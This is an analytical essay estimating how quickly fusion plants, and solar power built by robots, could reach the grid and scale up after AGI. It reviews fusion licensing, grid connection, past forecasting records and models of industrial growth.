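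Licensing is a smaller obstacle for fusion than the history of nuclear power might suggest. A fission plant in the United States needs a federal licence and a long safety review. In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to regulate fusion under its rules for radioactive by-products, which also cover materials in hospitals and factories. The NRC published a detailed proposal, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines*, in February 2026, and says a federal law requires it to finish the rules by the end of 2027. State agencies will probably license many of the plants, according to Mondaq.

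Tennessee has already issued a commercial fusion licence. Type One Energy (2026) announced its application on 29 January 2026, and the state granted the licence seven months later, on 31 August. *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (Nuclear Newswire, 2026) reports that the company can now break ground on the first phase of its project, which starts with a prototype, so the power plant may need further approvals. Fission still looks slow in comparison. TerraPower chose the site for its new fission plant in Wyoming in 2021 and began construction of the plant in April 2026 (ANS, *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, 2026).

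ARC received county planning approval in August 2025, according to Axios' *Fusion isn't here — but leading startup is making construction progress* (2025). It still needs several state permits, including a radioactive materials licence from Virginia's health department, according to the Royal Examiner.

The grid connection takes longer. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) applied in April 2026 for a connection to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. The company's *Going to the grid* says that four to six years can pass between the start of PJM's studies and the first electricity. PJM studies many proposed power plants together, decides which lines and substations need upgrading, and then has the work done. CFS applied early so that this could happen while it builds ARC.

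### An illustrative estimate of the lag

These steps allow a rough calculation of the time from AGI to the first fusion power on a grid. It is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that AGI arrives in December 2026, that every project is still in its present state then, and that each step works the first time.

Some of the durations come from companies' schedules. CFS should need about half a year to finish SPARC. Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, has said ARC's construction will begin immediately after SPARC turns on in 2027, according to a Reuters story in Air Freight News. If ARC delivers power in 2032, that leaves about five years, assumed here to be four for construction and one for commissioning, when engineers test the finished plant and bring it up to power. The licence takes as long as Type One's did. A five-year grid connection process that started in April 2026 has 4.3 years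 left.

Other durations are guesses. The calculation includes a year to get SPARC above Q = 1 and another to revise ARC's design using the results. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) says it has already done much of the design work and published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics in June. The calculation also includes five years to supply the lithium, based on the time allowed for one blanket in a European plan described by Ward and colleagues. That is optimistic, because nobody has yet built a suitable enrichment plant.

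| Step | Years at today's speed | Kind of work | When it can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish SPARC | 0.5 | Construction | Now |
| Get SPARC above Q = 1 | 1 | Testing | When SPARC is finished |
| Revise ARC's design | 1 | Design | After SPARC's results |
| License ARC | 0.6 | Law | Now |
| Build ARC and its magnets | 4 | Construction | After design and licence |
| Enrich lithium for the blanket | 5 | Production | Now |
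| Commission ARC | 1 | Testing | After construction, with lithium ready |
| Connect ARC to the grid | 4.3 | Studies, law and construction | Already under way |

The longest chain of steps, from SPARC through ARC's design, construction and commissioning, takes 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 7.5 years. The lithium would be ready after five years, so it would not delay the plant, and neither would the licence or the grid connection. ARC would first produce power in mid-2034.

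The estimate can be repeated under three assumptions about AI. In the first, AI does design and analysis ten times as fast but changes nothing else. In the second, construction, production and testing also run twice as fast. In the third, robots and parallel test facilities make construction, production and testing five times as fast. Licensing and grid connection take as long as they do now in all three, because they depend on public bodies and on a queue of other projects.

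| Assumption | Years to first grid power | What sets the date | Years if ARC needs no new grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | 7.5 | Building ARC | 7.5 |
| Faster design and analysis only | 6.6 | Building ARC | 6.6 |
| Construction and testing also 2 times faster | 4.3 | Grid connection | 3.4 |
| Construction and testing 5 times faster | 4.3 | Grid connection | 1.6 |

AI that only thinks faster saves less than a year. Doubling the speed of physical work saves more than two further years, and the grid connection then becomes the longest step. After that, robots that build five times as fast would make no difference to the date unless PJM also sped up or ARC sold its power directly to a neighbour. Selling directly is plausible, because Google has agreed to buy half of ARC's output and Virginia has many data centres. Without the wait for the grid, the time needed to build ARC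 again determines the date in both of the faster cases. Enriching the lithium takes longer, but it can start at once and finish before ARC is built. In the fastest case, ARC takes about ten months to build and the licence takes seven.

Several of the assumptions could easily be wrong. For example, CFS intends to start building ARC while SPARC is still running, which would cut the main chain to 5.5 years at today's speed. Lithium supply would then take longest, at six years including commissioning, so faster design work wouldn't bring first power forward unless it led to a blanket that needs less enriched lithium.

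If problems with SPARC meant it took three years to pass Q = 1, and CFS waited for it, the total at today's speed would rise to 9.5 years. CFS also has to find more money, because the billion dollars it raised for ARC in August 2026 won't fully pay for the plant, Fusion Energy Base reports.

Regulators or investors might also insist on seeing how the wall materials hold up before construction starts. Exposing the materials to neutrons for five years would then bring the total to about six years, even if construction were five times faster and a suitable neutron source existed today. Parallel test facilities can't shorten that exposure, so the third assumption is too optimistic about this kind of test.

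The lag also depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrived in November 2030, the Metaculus median for the first "general" system, and fusion had kept to the 7.5-year schedule until then, ARC would already be under construction. The lag would then be about 3.6 years at today's speed, 1.8 years if physical work ran twice as fast, and 0.7 years if it ran five times as fast. A forecast of "fusion power a year after AGI" could therefore come true largely because of work people did before AGI arrived.

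### From one plant to 5,000

A single plant would make almost no difference to the world's energy supply. Supplying ten per cent of the world's energy use, or roughly 2 terawatts, would take about 5,000 plants of 400 megawatts running all the time. CFS hopes to deploy "thousands" of plants, according to Nuclear News.

Going from one plant to 5,000 takes about 12 doublings. To get there in five years, the fleet would have to double about every five months from the day the first plant opened. If a plant took five years to build, all 5,000 would already have to be under construction on that day. If construction and commissioning took only one year, a fleet growing at that rate would reach about 900 plants after four years, and builders would have to finish the other 4,100 in the fifth. Ward and colleagues estimate that the fission industry can currently build about ten plants a year. At $3 billion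 each, the plants finished in the fifth year would cost about $12 trillion, roughly a tenth of annual world output.

New energy sources have never grown this fast. Lopes Cardozo and colleagues compared fission, wind and solar power and found that installed capacity typically doubled every two to four years in the early decades. At one doubling every three years, 12 doublings take 36 years.

Even that is probably too fast, because exponential growth doesn't usually continue until the end. Lopes Cardozo and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Once the fleet has reached its final size, factories only have to replace old plants. If plants last 50 years, a fleet of 5,000 needs 100 new ones a year. Investors would not want to pay for factories that could build 1,000 a year if most of them would soon be idle. In the model, the industry therefore grows exponentially until it can build 100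 plants a year, and then keeps building at that rate. The switch happens at this size:

fleet at the switch = final fleet × (growth time / plant lifetime)

The growth time is how long the fleet takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, which is 4.3 years if it doubles every three years. With a lifetime of 50 years, the switch comes at 5,000 × 4.3 / 50, or about 430 plants. The fleet takes 26 years to reach that size and another 46 to reach 5,000, a total of 72 years. If people expected fusion to eventually supply 30% of the world's energy, they would build more factories, and the fleet would pass 5,000 plants after about 43 years.

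The dates in the 2015 paper follow from this pattern, with three demonstration plants in the early 2050s, ten commercial plants in the early 2060s and 100 in the early 2070s. Ward and Lopes Cardozo, who also worked on the 2026 paper, now describe a scenario with demonstration plants by 2040, ten commercial plants by 2050 and the number growing tenfold every decade after that. The starting dates are more than a decade earlier, but the fleet still doubles every three years.

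PJM forecasts that by 2036 its region will need another 66,000 megawatts at times of peak summer demand, the output of 165 plants like ARC. If the first plant opened in 2034 and the world's fleet doubled every three years, there would be 165 plants in about 2056.

Fuel also limits how fast the fleet can grow, because each new plant needs some tritium to start. If the fleet doubled every five months, every running plant would have to supply enough tritium to start 1.7 new plants a year. If a new plant needs 2 kilograms, each running plant would have to produce a surplus of 3.4 kilograms a year, about 6% of what it burns, on top of the margin for losses. If the fleet doubled every three years, a surplus of less than 1% would be enough. Lithium-6 might be harder to find. At 100 tonnes a plant, 5,000 plants would need 500,000 tonnes, or 5,000 times what Oak Ridge made in a decade.

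Lopes Cardozo and colleagues point out that a fast-growing fleet of fusion plants delivers no net energy if its plants take too long to produce the energy that went into building them. If the fleet doubled every five months, each plant would have to produce that much energy within about seven months for the fleet to deliver any net energy.

*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) predicts that industrial capacity, supply chains, sites, permits and finance will limit the growth of fusion power even when it can compete on cost.

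### Why it might go faster

People who expect rapid progress can reply that all these figures describe plants like ARC, and that AGI might design something better. A smaller machine would need less steel, less lithium and less construction time on site. SPARC's strong magnets already make it much smaller than older designs with the same performance. Ward and colleagues themselves recommend compact reactors and blankets that use natural lithium. Helion plans to use a different fuel, deuterium and helium-3. It would not need a lithium blanket, but that fuel requires a much hotter plasma.

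Small plants would also suit more customers. *Potential Early Markets for Fusion Energy* (2021) cites an estimate that 85% of the growth in electricity demand will come from countries with below-average economic and institutional readiness. Such countries would find small, modular plants easier to finance and absorb than large ones.

Smaller plants require more doublings. If each produced 50 megawatts, the world would need 40,000 of them to supply a tenth of its energy, which adds three doublings. Small size alone has not brought much faster growth. Solar panels are tiny compared with fission reactors, yet Lopes Cardozo and colleagues found that a doubling time of three years fitted both reasonably well. Small units have more of an advantage in cost, because manufacturers learn from making thousands of them.

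Fusion costs may fall further than cautious forecasters expect. The website Live in the Future quotes Egemen Kolemen, one of the physicists who used AI to avoid tearing instabilities at DIII-D, as saying, "We haven't built the thing yet, so we don't know." He compares a pessimistic study from ETH Zurich with forecasts from around 2000 that solar power would stay expensive, which proved wrong when China began producing panels in huge numbers.

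Better simulations could also reduce the number of tests needed, or let companies build many plants at once without waiting for results from the first. The argument about idle factories may also matter less, because it is about what makes economic sense for investors, and governments at war have built far more factories than they would later need. If robots built the factories and could later convert them to make other products, overbuilding would waste much less.

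But building thousands of plants before any has run for long is risky. Ward and colleagues expect operators to replace a plant's blanket every five years. In the five-year scenario, the world would finish its 5,000th plant just as the first was due for a new blanket. If the walls or the blanket had a flaw that took three years to appear, about 170 plants would be running by the time it appeared in the first one, with hundreds more under construction. AI might quickly find the cause and design a repair, but workers or robots would then have to open hundreds of radioactive machines to install it.

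## How fusion forecasts have fared, and what is forecast for after AGI

The estimate of 7.5 years to ARC's first power assumes that every step works the first time. Large fusion projects have almost never gone that smoothly. Their record also helps in judging newer forecasts, including one in which fusion power arrives within two years of superintelligence.

### Early promises and the 1976 plan

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research laboratory, said he was 90% certain that neutrons from a machine called ZETA came from hot fusion, but by May his researchers had found that the neutrons had another cause.

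American planners made a more careful forecast in 1976, at the agency that became part of the Department of Energy a year later. They set out several programmes with different budgets. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), whose anonymous writer is a plasma physicist, these would have delivered fusion in 15 to 30 years (between about 1991 and 2006). The plan also included a budget, later known as "fusion never", that would keep existing facilities open but build nothing new. Actual American funding has been lower than this budget.

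The 1976 dates depended on funding that never came, so they can't be counted as either failed or successful predictions. The planners might have missed them even with full funding.

Physicists did make rapid progress for a while. They track it with the triple product, which is the product of a plasma's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. The best value doubled every 1.8 years between 1970 and 2000, and rose about 100,000-fold in all. The physicist points out that someone would have built a commercial reactor in 2005 if that trend had continued. It stopped because researchers had got about as much as they could from medium-sized tokamaks, and no country would pay alone for the large one they needed next.

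### ITER and the National Ignition Facility

The large tokamak is ITER, which the European Union, the United States, China and four other partners are building in southern France. They designed it to reach a Q of 10, though it won't generate electricity. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. They later moved the date to about 2020, then to 2025 and, in 2024, to 2034. After 18 years the start was still ten years away. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because the operators now plan to begin with a more complete machine.)

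ITER's latest delay came mostly from defective components rather than plasma physics. Sections of the vacuum chamber didn't fit together accurately enough to weld, and cooling pipes in the heat shields had cracked. In *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI*, Becker (2025) expects no power plant based on ITER's research before the 2050s.

In 2022 a physicist writing for Astral Codex Ten thought ITER had largely kept to its schedule since 2014, and gave it a 50% chance of sustaining a Q above 5 by 2035. Two years later, ITER's managers scheduled its first experiments with tritium, which it needs for a high Q, for 2039. The physicist also gave SPARC a 30% chance of success by 2025 and a 70% chance by 2030. SPARC missed the 2025 date, as the physicist had thought likely, and the 2030 date has not yet passed.

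The National Ignition Facility had a different kind of delay. Its managers aimed to achieve ignition by September 2012, about three and a half years after they finished the laser, and their simulations suggested they would succeed. The early shots released far less energy than the simulations predicted. Researchers spent another ten years changing the laser pulse and the fuel capsule before a shot passed a Q of 1 in December 2022.

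Mati_Roy (2020) had asked on Metaculus, *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* The median answer from 138 forecasters was March 2024. If the December shot counts as ignition, the median was about 15 months too pessimistic, which is rare for fusion forecasts. But on 16 December, three days after the laboratory announced the result, Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous".

The likely reason is that physicists use "ignition" in several senses. To some it means a plasma that keeps itself hot with no outside heating, which no laboratory has sustained. The laboratory's own test, which it met in 2022, was whether fusion released more energy than the laser delivered. Some researchers had claimed ignition for a shot in August 2021 because the fuel heated itself faster than it lost heat, although the shot released only about 70% as much energy as the laser delivered. The facility is also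 a weapons-research laser, which many people wouldn't call a reactor.

### Why fusion was always 30 years away

According to an old joke, fusion is 30 years away and always will be. Fusion physicists often blame the delay on a lack of money. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan calls the funding "sub-critical" for much of that time. It surged after the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsed in the late 1980s, when oil was cheap, and the American programme then stagnated for 20 years. Astral Codex Ten notes that in 2016 the United States spent twice as much on peanut subsidies as on fusion research.

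Paz-Soldan directs a fusion research centre at Columbia University, and his field gains if governments accept this explanation. But the timing supports it. The triple product rose quickly on machines that governments had paid for in the 1970s and 1980s, and stalled when governments stopped building bigger ones.

The other explanation is that researchers underestimated the problem. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that a fusion experiment takes 10 to 15 years from its start to get near its peak performance. The TFTR tokamak at Princeton took 12 years to reach its record, the National Ignition Facility took 13 to pass a Q of 1, and JET took 14 to reach its best Q. Some of the delay was deliberate, because operators put off using tritium, which makes a tokamak radioactive and harder to modify. Becker found no company whose schedule allowed for such a period.

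More money would have let researchers build these machines sooner. Underfunding explains less of the delay at ITER and the National Ignition Facility, which had billions of dollars and were still about ten years late or more. It probably accounts for much of the time lost before 2000, and technical difficulty for much of the time lost since. The two causes also overlap, because nobody knows how hard it will be to make some parts work, such as a complete breeding blanket, until someone pays to build them.

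Rising private investment now provides a test of the first explanation. A chart in Paz-Soldan's essay puts total funding for fusion companies at roughly $7 billion by 2024. nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026), a repost of a press feature, gives $3.3 billion for 2025 and $3.8 billion for the first eight months of 2026. On these figures, companies raised about as much in those 20 months as in all the years before. If a lack of money was the main obstacle, they should start to meet their target dates.

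### Helion's promises

Helion has promised earlier dates than almost any other fusion company. Its machines use magnets to squeeze a plasma until some of it fuses. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current into capacitors, which store the energy, so such a plant would need no steam turbine.

| Date of promise | What Helion or its chairman promised | Due | Position in late 2026 |
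|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Break-even | By 2021 | Missed |
| 2021 | Net electricity from the Polaris prototype | 2024 | Missed, and Helion has dropped "net" from the goal |
| 2022 | Q above 1, and answers to every question needed to design a mass-produced generator | 2024 | No announcement of either |
| 2023 | A plant supplying Microsoft | 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power by the end of 2030 |

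The first promise comes from a 2018 news report, as quoted in SNS's *HELION* (2025). Helion made the second when it announced a $500 million funding round led by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was also Helion's chairman. Altman made the third in a recruitment post, *Helion Needs You*. In the same post he describes a goal of building enough plants in ten years to meet the world's present demand for electricity, and a factory that makes one machine a day. At 50 megawatts per machine, ten years of daily production would cover about 5% of that demand, so Helion would need nearly 20 such factories.

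Polaris began operating around the end of 2024, so building it took nearly all the time Helion had allowed for the result. In February 2026, Helion (2026) announced that the machine had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees. That is progress, but it falls short of the 2024 goal.

Helion now says that Polaris will "demonstrate electricity from fusion". Its *Converting fusion energy into electricity* says the company dropped "net" because the term was unclear and didn't suit the prototype's commercial purpose. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, replies that the term is common and means producing more electricity than the machine consumes.

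The new goal is much easier, because a single measurable joule from fusion would meet it. Polaris can store at least 50 megajoules in its capacitors. If a pulse uses 50 megajoules and the machine recovers 95% of it, fusion has to add more than 2.5 megajoules of electricity to produce any net gain, or more than 5 if the machine recovers only 90%.

Helion signed its contract with Microsoft in 2023, and experts immediately doubted its 2028 date (MIT Climate, *This startup says its first fusion plant is five years away*, 2023). In February 2026, Fortune (2026) still reported that Helion aimed to put power on the grid in 2028. That summer, Helion's public affairs director told a conference that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. She said the contract requires it to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year. According to Neuhauser, it is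 unclear whether this includes supplying any electricity, so Helion might meet the contract without delivering what most people thought it had promised. In November, Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) gave the end of 2030 as the new date for full power.

The physics is also in dispute. In a 2026 paper, the French physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Helion's design also requires the fuel nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and the German physicist Karl Lackner found that they probably can't. Helion replies that it recovers energy more efficiently than critics suppose, and does so before the nuclei cool. Outsiders can't easily check this. Energy Connects' *Altman’s $3.7 Billion Fusion Startup Leaves Scientists Puzzled*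 reports that, unlike its large rivals, the company doesn't publish experimental results.

Promising early dates has helped Helion raise about $1.5 billion, and investors have kept funding it after it missed them. Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*, reports that the company added $35 million to its latest round a week after Neuhauser's article. Still, Helion is one company, and its promises for 2024 both depended on the same machine, so its record is a weaker reason to distrust everyone else's dates than to distrust its own.

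### Forecasts tied to AGI

Few published forecasts for fusion start from AGI. The most precise is Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10%* (2024), where the 10% is a share of the world's energy. In the latest available figure, from early 2025, 35 forecasters put the chance at 12%, with a range of 5% to 25%. This milestone, a large share of energy use, is the last of the four stages. The title doesn't define AGI, and the median forecast dates for AGI under Metaculus' two best-known definitions are three years apart.

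Other forecasters on the same platform expect fusion to grow much more slowly. In late 2025, their median date for fusion to supply 0.1% of the world's primary energy was July 2051, and they gave it only about a one-in-four chance of happening before August 2040. If AGI arrived in November 2030, the Metaculus median for the first "general" system, the faster forecast would require fusion to supply 10% by November 2035. Someone who accepted both forecasts would have to believe that in about half of the cases where fusion reaches 0.1% before August 2040, it grows explosively almost at once.

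The two forecasts conflict less if AGI comes later, and different people made them. But 12% looks high for something that requires about 5,000 plants in five years. With so few forecasters and an answer many years away, we can't reliably tell a 12% chance from a 3% one.

The boldest dated forecast is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the more hopeful of its two endings, developers slow down to make their AI safe, and by February 2028 they have a system better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, which would count as AGI by almost any definition. Superintelligence follows in April. In the scenario's 2029, robots are a common sight, and people also have fusion power, quantum computers and cures for many diseases. That puts fusion power 9 to 20 months after superintelligence.

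They don't specify a milestone. If they mean one plant selling electricity, the date is just about possible, based on the earlier calculation for ARC. If work continues at today's speed until April 2028 and all physical work then runs five times faster, ARC would produce power in mid-2029, provided nothing went wrong and it needed no new grid connection. The scenario includes most of these conditions. AI companies convert car factories to make robots, with output heading for a million a month by mid-2028, and the government sets up special zones with little red tape. For fusion power to be commonplace in 2029, however, builders would need to finish thousands of plants within months of the first.

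Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of the scenario guesswork, and it mentions fusion only in passing. They are known for forecasting AI, which is little evidence of how well they judge power plants. Vague milestones also make a forecast hard to score. In December 2015, for example, Heimer (2015) expected in *Prediction* that private companies would take "a major step toward commercially viable fusion" in 2016. No obvious breakthrough followed, but almost any good experiment could have counted as a major step.

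In online debates, some people argue that large-scale fusion is quite plausible within five years of AGI if governments don't restrict growth. They assume AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence, and they don't define "large-scale". They point out that the total mass of a fruit fly population can double in days, so an AI that mastered biotechnology might build equipment far faster than any industry has. Sceptics reply that a superintelligence would have to start with existing tools and use them to make better ones before the final machine could be built. They add that even with a complete blueprint for the atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project would still have had to build its uranium and plutonium plants. This is a strong objection to the forecast if it means a fleet of conventional fusion plants. The objection is weaker if self-copying machines are possible, but then the forecast depends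 mostly on those machines and very little on fusion.

Leaders of AI companies are less specific. In January 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that "fusion's gonna work" in the next few years. Becker reports that Altman was relying on Helion, in which he had invested more than $375 million, and did not make the date depend on AGI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has said that AI could help achieve fusion, but he gave no date or milestone, so his statement can't be scored as a forecast.

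### Which past delays AGI would have shortened

Past delays had different causes, and AGI would affect some more than others. The 1976 programmes lacked money. AGI could make design much cheaper, but somebody would still have to pay for steel, magnets and buildings. Rapid economic growth would make these easier to afford, and technology companies that need electricity for AI are already paying some of these costs.

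ITER's latest delay came mainly from manufacturing faults. AI that inspected every part might have found them years earlier, before workers installed any of the parts. But it could not have changed the decision to divide the work among seven partners, which made the parts harder to coordinate.

Better thinking would have helped most at the National Ignition Facility, because the simulations were wrong. But physicists learned what the simulations had missed by firing the laser, which they can do only about once a day, and by making better capsules. AGI might have cut the ten-year delay to three or four years, though that is a guess. Outsiders can't tell whether Helion's obstacle is engineering or physics. If Nicolas and Lackner are right, AGI could save the company years by showing early that its design won't work.

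The delays can also be compared with the original schedules.

| Project and goal | Time allowed | Time taken or now expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, ignition | 3.5 years | 13.7 years | 3.9 |
| ITER, first operation | 10 years | 28 years | 2.8 |
| Polaris, net electricity | 3 years | More than 5 years | More than 1.6 |
| SPARC, end of construction | 4 years | 6 years | 1.5 |

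Four projects are a tiny sample, and people write more about late projects than punctual ones. SPARC, which has the lowest ratio, is the only one judged on construction alone. Still, if these ratios applied to ARC, its 7.5 years at today's speed would become 11 to 29 years. In the fastest case, with physical work five times faster and no wait for the grid, 1.6 years would become about 2.5 to 6.

AGI might lower the ratios as well as speed up each step, because many delays start with a mistake that someone could have caught. But it might also raise the ratios, because people on a project that moves five times faster have less time to notice a problem before they build the next part on top of it, and the companies most confident in AI may set the most ambitious dates.

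Fusion has usually progressed more slowly than forecast, but AI has lately progressed faster. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem much sooner than most of the LEAP panel's experts probably expected. A forecast for fusion after AGI has to account for both records. AI's early results are better evidence of how fast AI could design a fusion plant than of how fast anyone could build one.

SPARC should soon provide better evidence than any of these comparisons. If Loarte's 10 to 15 years apply, it will approach its best performance between 2037 and 2042. The Metaculus median for a Q of at least 5 is July 2037, near the start of that range. CFS and Google DeepMind hope that AI will help run the machine from the beginning. If the operators get near the design Q of 10 within two or three years of starting, AI may have begun to shorten the slow process of learning how a new machine behaves. SPARC's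 strong magnets and well-tested design could also explain such a result, so a similar result at a second machine would help.

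## Solar power built by robots: a worked estimate of energy growth after AGI

Solar power, unlike fusion, has a detailed public estimate of how fast it could grow after AGI. Damon Binder published it in 2026 in a five-part series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Like the procedure that Denain and Ho propose, it starts from a defined technology and stated assumptions about the AI. Binder estimates that robots could double a specially designed solar power system about every two weeks. This rate is an upper limit, and the economy would first need several years to build enough robots and factories to get near it.

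### An economy that doubles every year

Binder begins with the whole economy and assumes that robots and AI take over all human work while production methods stay as they are. With no shortage of workers, growth depends on how fast factories, machines and power plants can produce more of themselves.

The data come from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium, for example, includes the electricity, ore and machinery that go into a dollar's worth of metal. Binder adds figures on how much equipment each of 398 industries uses and how fast that equipment wears out. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to use such numbers to calculate the fastest growth an economy can sustain if it reinvests everything it makes.

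In a simple case, $100 billion worth of factories can make $60 billion worth of new factories a year, after replacing whatever has worn out. The factories then grow at a continuous rate of 60% a year and double in 0.69 / 0.6, or just under 1.2 years. Binder's calculation covers all industries and finds the mix that grows fastest. In that mix, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with about 1% of US output now.

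In the table, each row adds a cost to those above it.

| Costs included | Doubling time if factories run day and night, with normal stoppages (years) | Doubling time if they never stop (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Mining gets harder and fossil fuels are phased out | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Deliveries and construction take time | 1.2 | 0.73 |
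| Some output goes to consumers | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Robots add little to the doubling time because they should be cheap compared with the work they do. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour, day and night, earns back its cost in six weeks. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an essay for general readers, says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. In the series, however, the same rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's factory hours.

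With today's technology, solar power would slow this economy down. Running everything on solar panels and batteries at the prices expected for 2030 gives a doubling time of about 1.5 years, compared with 0.88 years for fossil fuels. The solar estimate is optimistic because it assumes batteries that hold only four hours of electricity. When a reader objected to this in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed that four hours was not enough.

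Other assumptions are too cautious. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and a machine that will soon be a tiny part of a much larger economy doesn't have to last 30 years. Some older methods would also become attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery for each ton of steel, which is a good trade-off when labour is almost free. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines such changes and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, still without any new technology.

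Using other methods, the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, even if machines did no research.

### Why the first doubling is slower

These figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, and it has hardly any suitable robots. Binder therefore models the transition and finds that electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. The number of robots would grow faster, from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, because power plants are expensive and the electricity industry is already large.

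Four years is probably the most useful number in the series for forecasting how long after AGI something will come. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. If every country kept to the American schedule, together they would add another 3.5 terawatts in the first four years, more than the 2 terawatts that 5,000 fusion plants like ARC would supply.

However, the four years are counted from when robots can do all the necessary work, not from when AI can do all the thinking. The estimate also assumes that investors act quickly. In Binder's model, the first doubling takes 2.4 years if factories run day and night and every new plant starts working immediately. Construction delays and the share of output that people consume lengthen this to four or five years.

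### Forethought's three stages

The research group Forethought had estimated the speed of an industrial explosion a year earlier. Its self-described rough research note, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), divides the explosion into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A manual worker with a phone camera and an AI adviser might become twice as productive, better-run firms might triple output, and office workers who switch to manual jobs might double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. These are guesses based on the gap between average and excellent workers and firms, and it seems doubtful that every firm could match the best.

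In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Each year, US factories produce value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI could shorten that to about one year. The agreement with Binder adds less support than an independent estimate would, because Binder helped suggest this approach to Forethought.

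Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects, based on the record of other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would then take 18 months in total, the three after that nine months, and so on. All the doublings together would take less than six years, however many there were, so something outside this calculation must stop the process.

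The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things very quickly. Forethought suggests that the fastest doubling time for machines is days or weeks, based on the breeding of fruit flies and of rats, whose numbers can double in about six weeks.

In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader objected that solar-powered robots could not multiply that fast because solar panels take too long to produce the energy used to make them. Another replied that no law of physics requires this to take a year, since some plants double within days using only sunlight. Binder's solar design shows in detail how engineers might shorten that time.

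### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy it took to build. If a solar field's payback time is ten days, then in one day it produces enough energy to build a tenth of another field. Even if its owners used all its output to build more fields, and everything else were free, they could not expand by more than 10% a day. In general:

growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time

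The doubling time is therefore at least 0.69 times the payback time, or about a week in this example. Today's large silicon installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, so they can't double in much less than eight months without energy from elsewhere. When Binder also counts the equipment and supplies that a solar-powered electricity industry uses indirectly, the payback time is 1.6 years, by far the longest of the industries he compares.

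There are two ways to shorten it: using less energy for each kilogram of material, or using fewer kilograms. The first can save only a limited amount, because separating iron or aluminium from its ore takes a minimum amount of energy and the best plants already use only about twice that. But today's panels are heavy mainly because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years, so they could do without most of their material if they didn't have to.

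### A solar system built to last a year

Binder designs every part to last one year. The panel resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over soil. Robots would roll it out and pin it to the ground with steel staples. The panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre, most of it plastic. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very well, turn the sunlight into electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. In this arrangement, called a tandem cell, the upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower layer absorbs infrared light that passes through the upper one.

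Aluminium cables on steel towers carry the electricity 1,000 kilometres. Iron-air batteries store energy for the night, turning iron ore into metal as they charge and letting the metal rust as they discharge. They waste almost half the energy, but their main ingredient costs almost nothing.

Building the whole system takes 0.90 megajoules for each watt it delivers on average. One watt provides 86,400 joules a day, so the payback time is 900,000 / 86,400, or 10.4 days.

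| Part of the system | Energy to build, per watt delivered (megajoules) | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, towers and converters | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

The time a solar power system takes to generate the energy used to build it depends more on its distance from the factory it powers than on the panels. A system with storage could generate that energy in 4.3 days if it were next to the factory, but would take 28 days if it were 3,000 kilometres away. Even if every process used only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, the system with 1,000 kilometres of cable would need 3.4 days.

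### Adding the factories

The 10.4-day figure excludes the energy needed to build the smelters, workshops and vehicles. This hardly matters in an ordinary economy, where a smelter makes metal for decades. It matters more in an economy that doubles every two weeks, because most smelters are only a few weeks old and have made very little metal.

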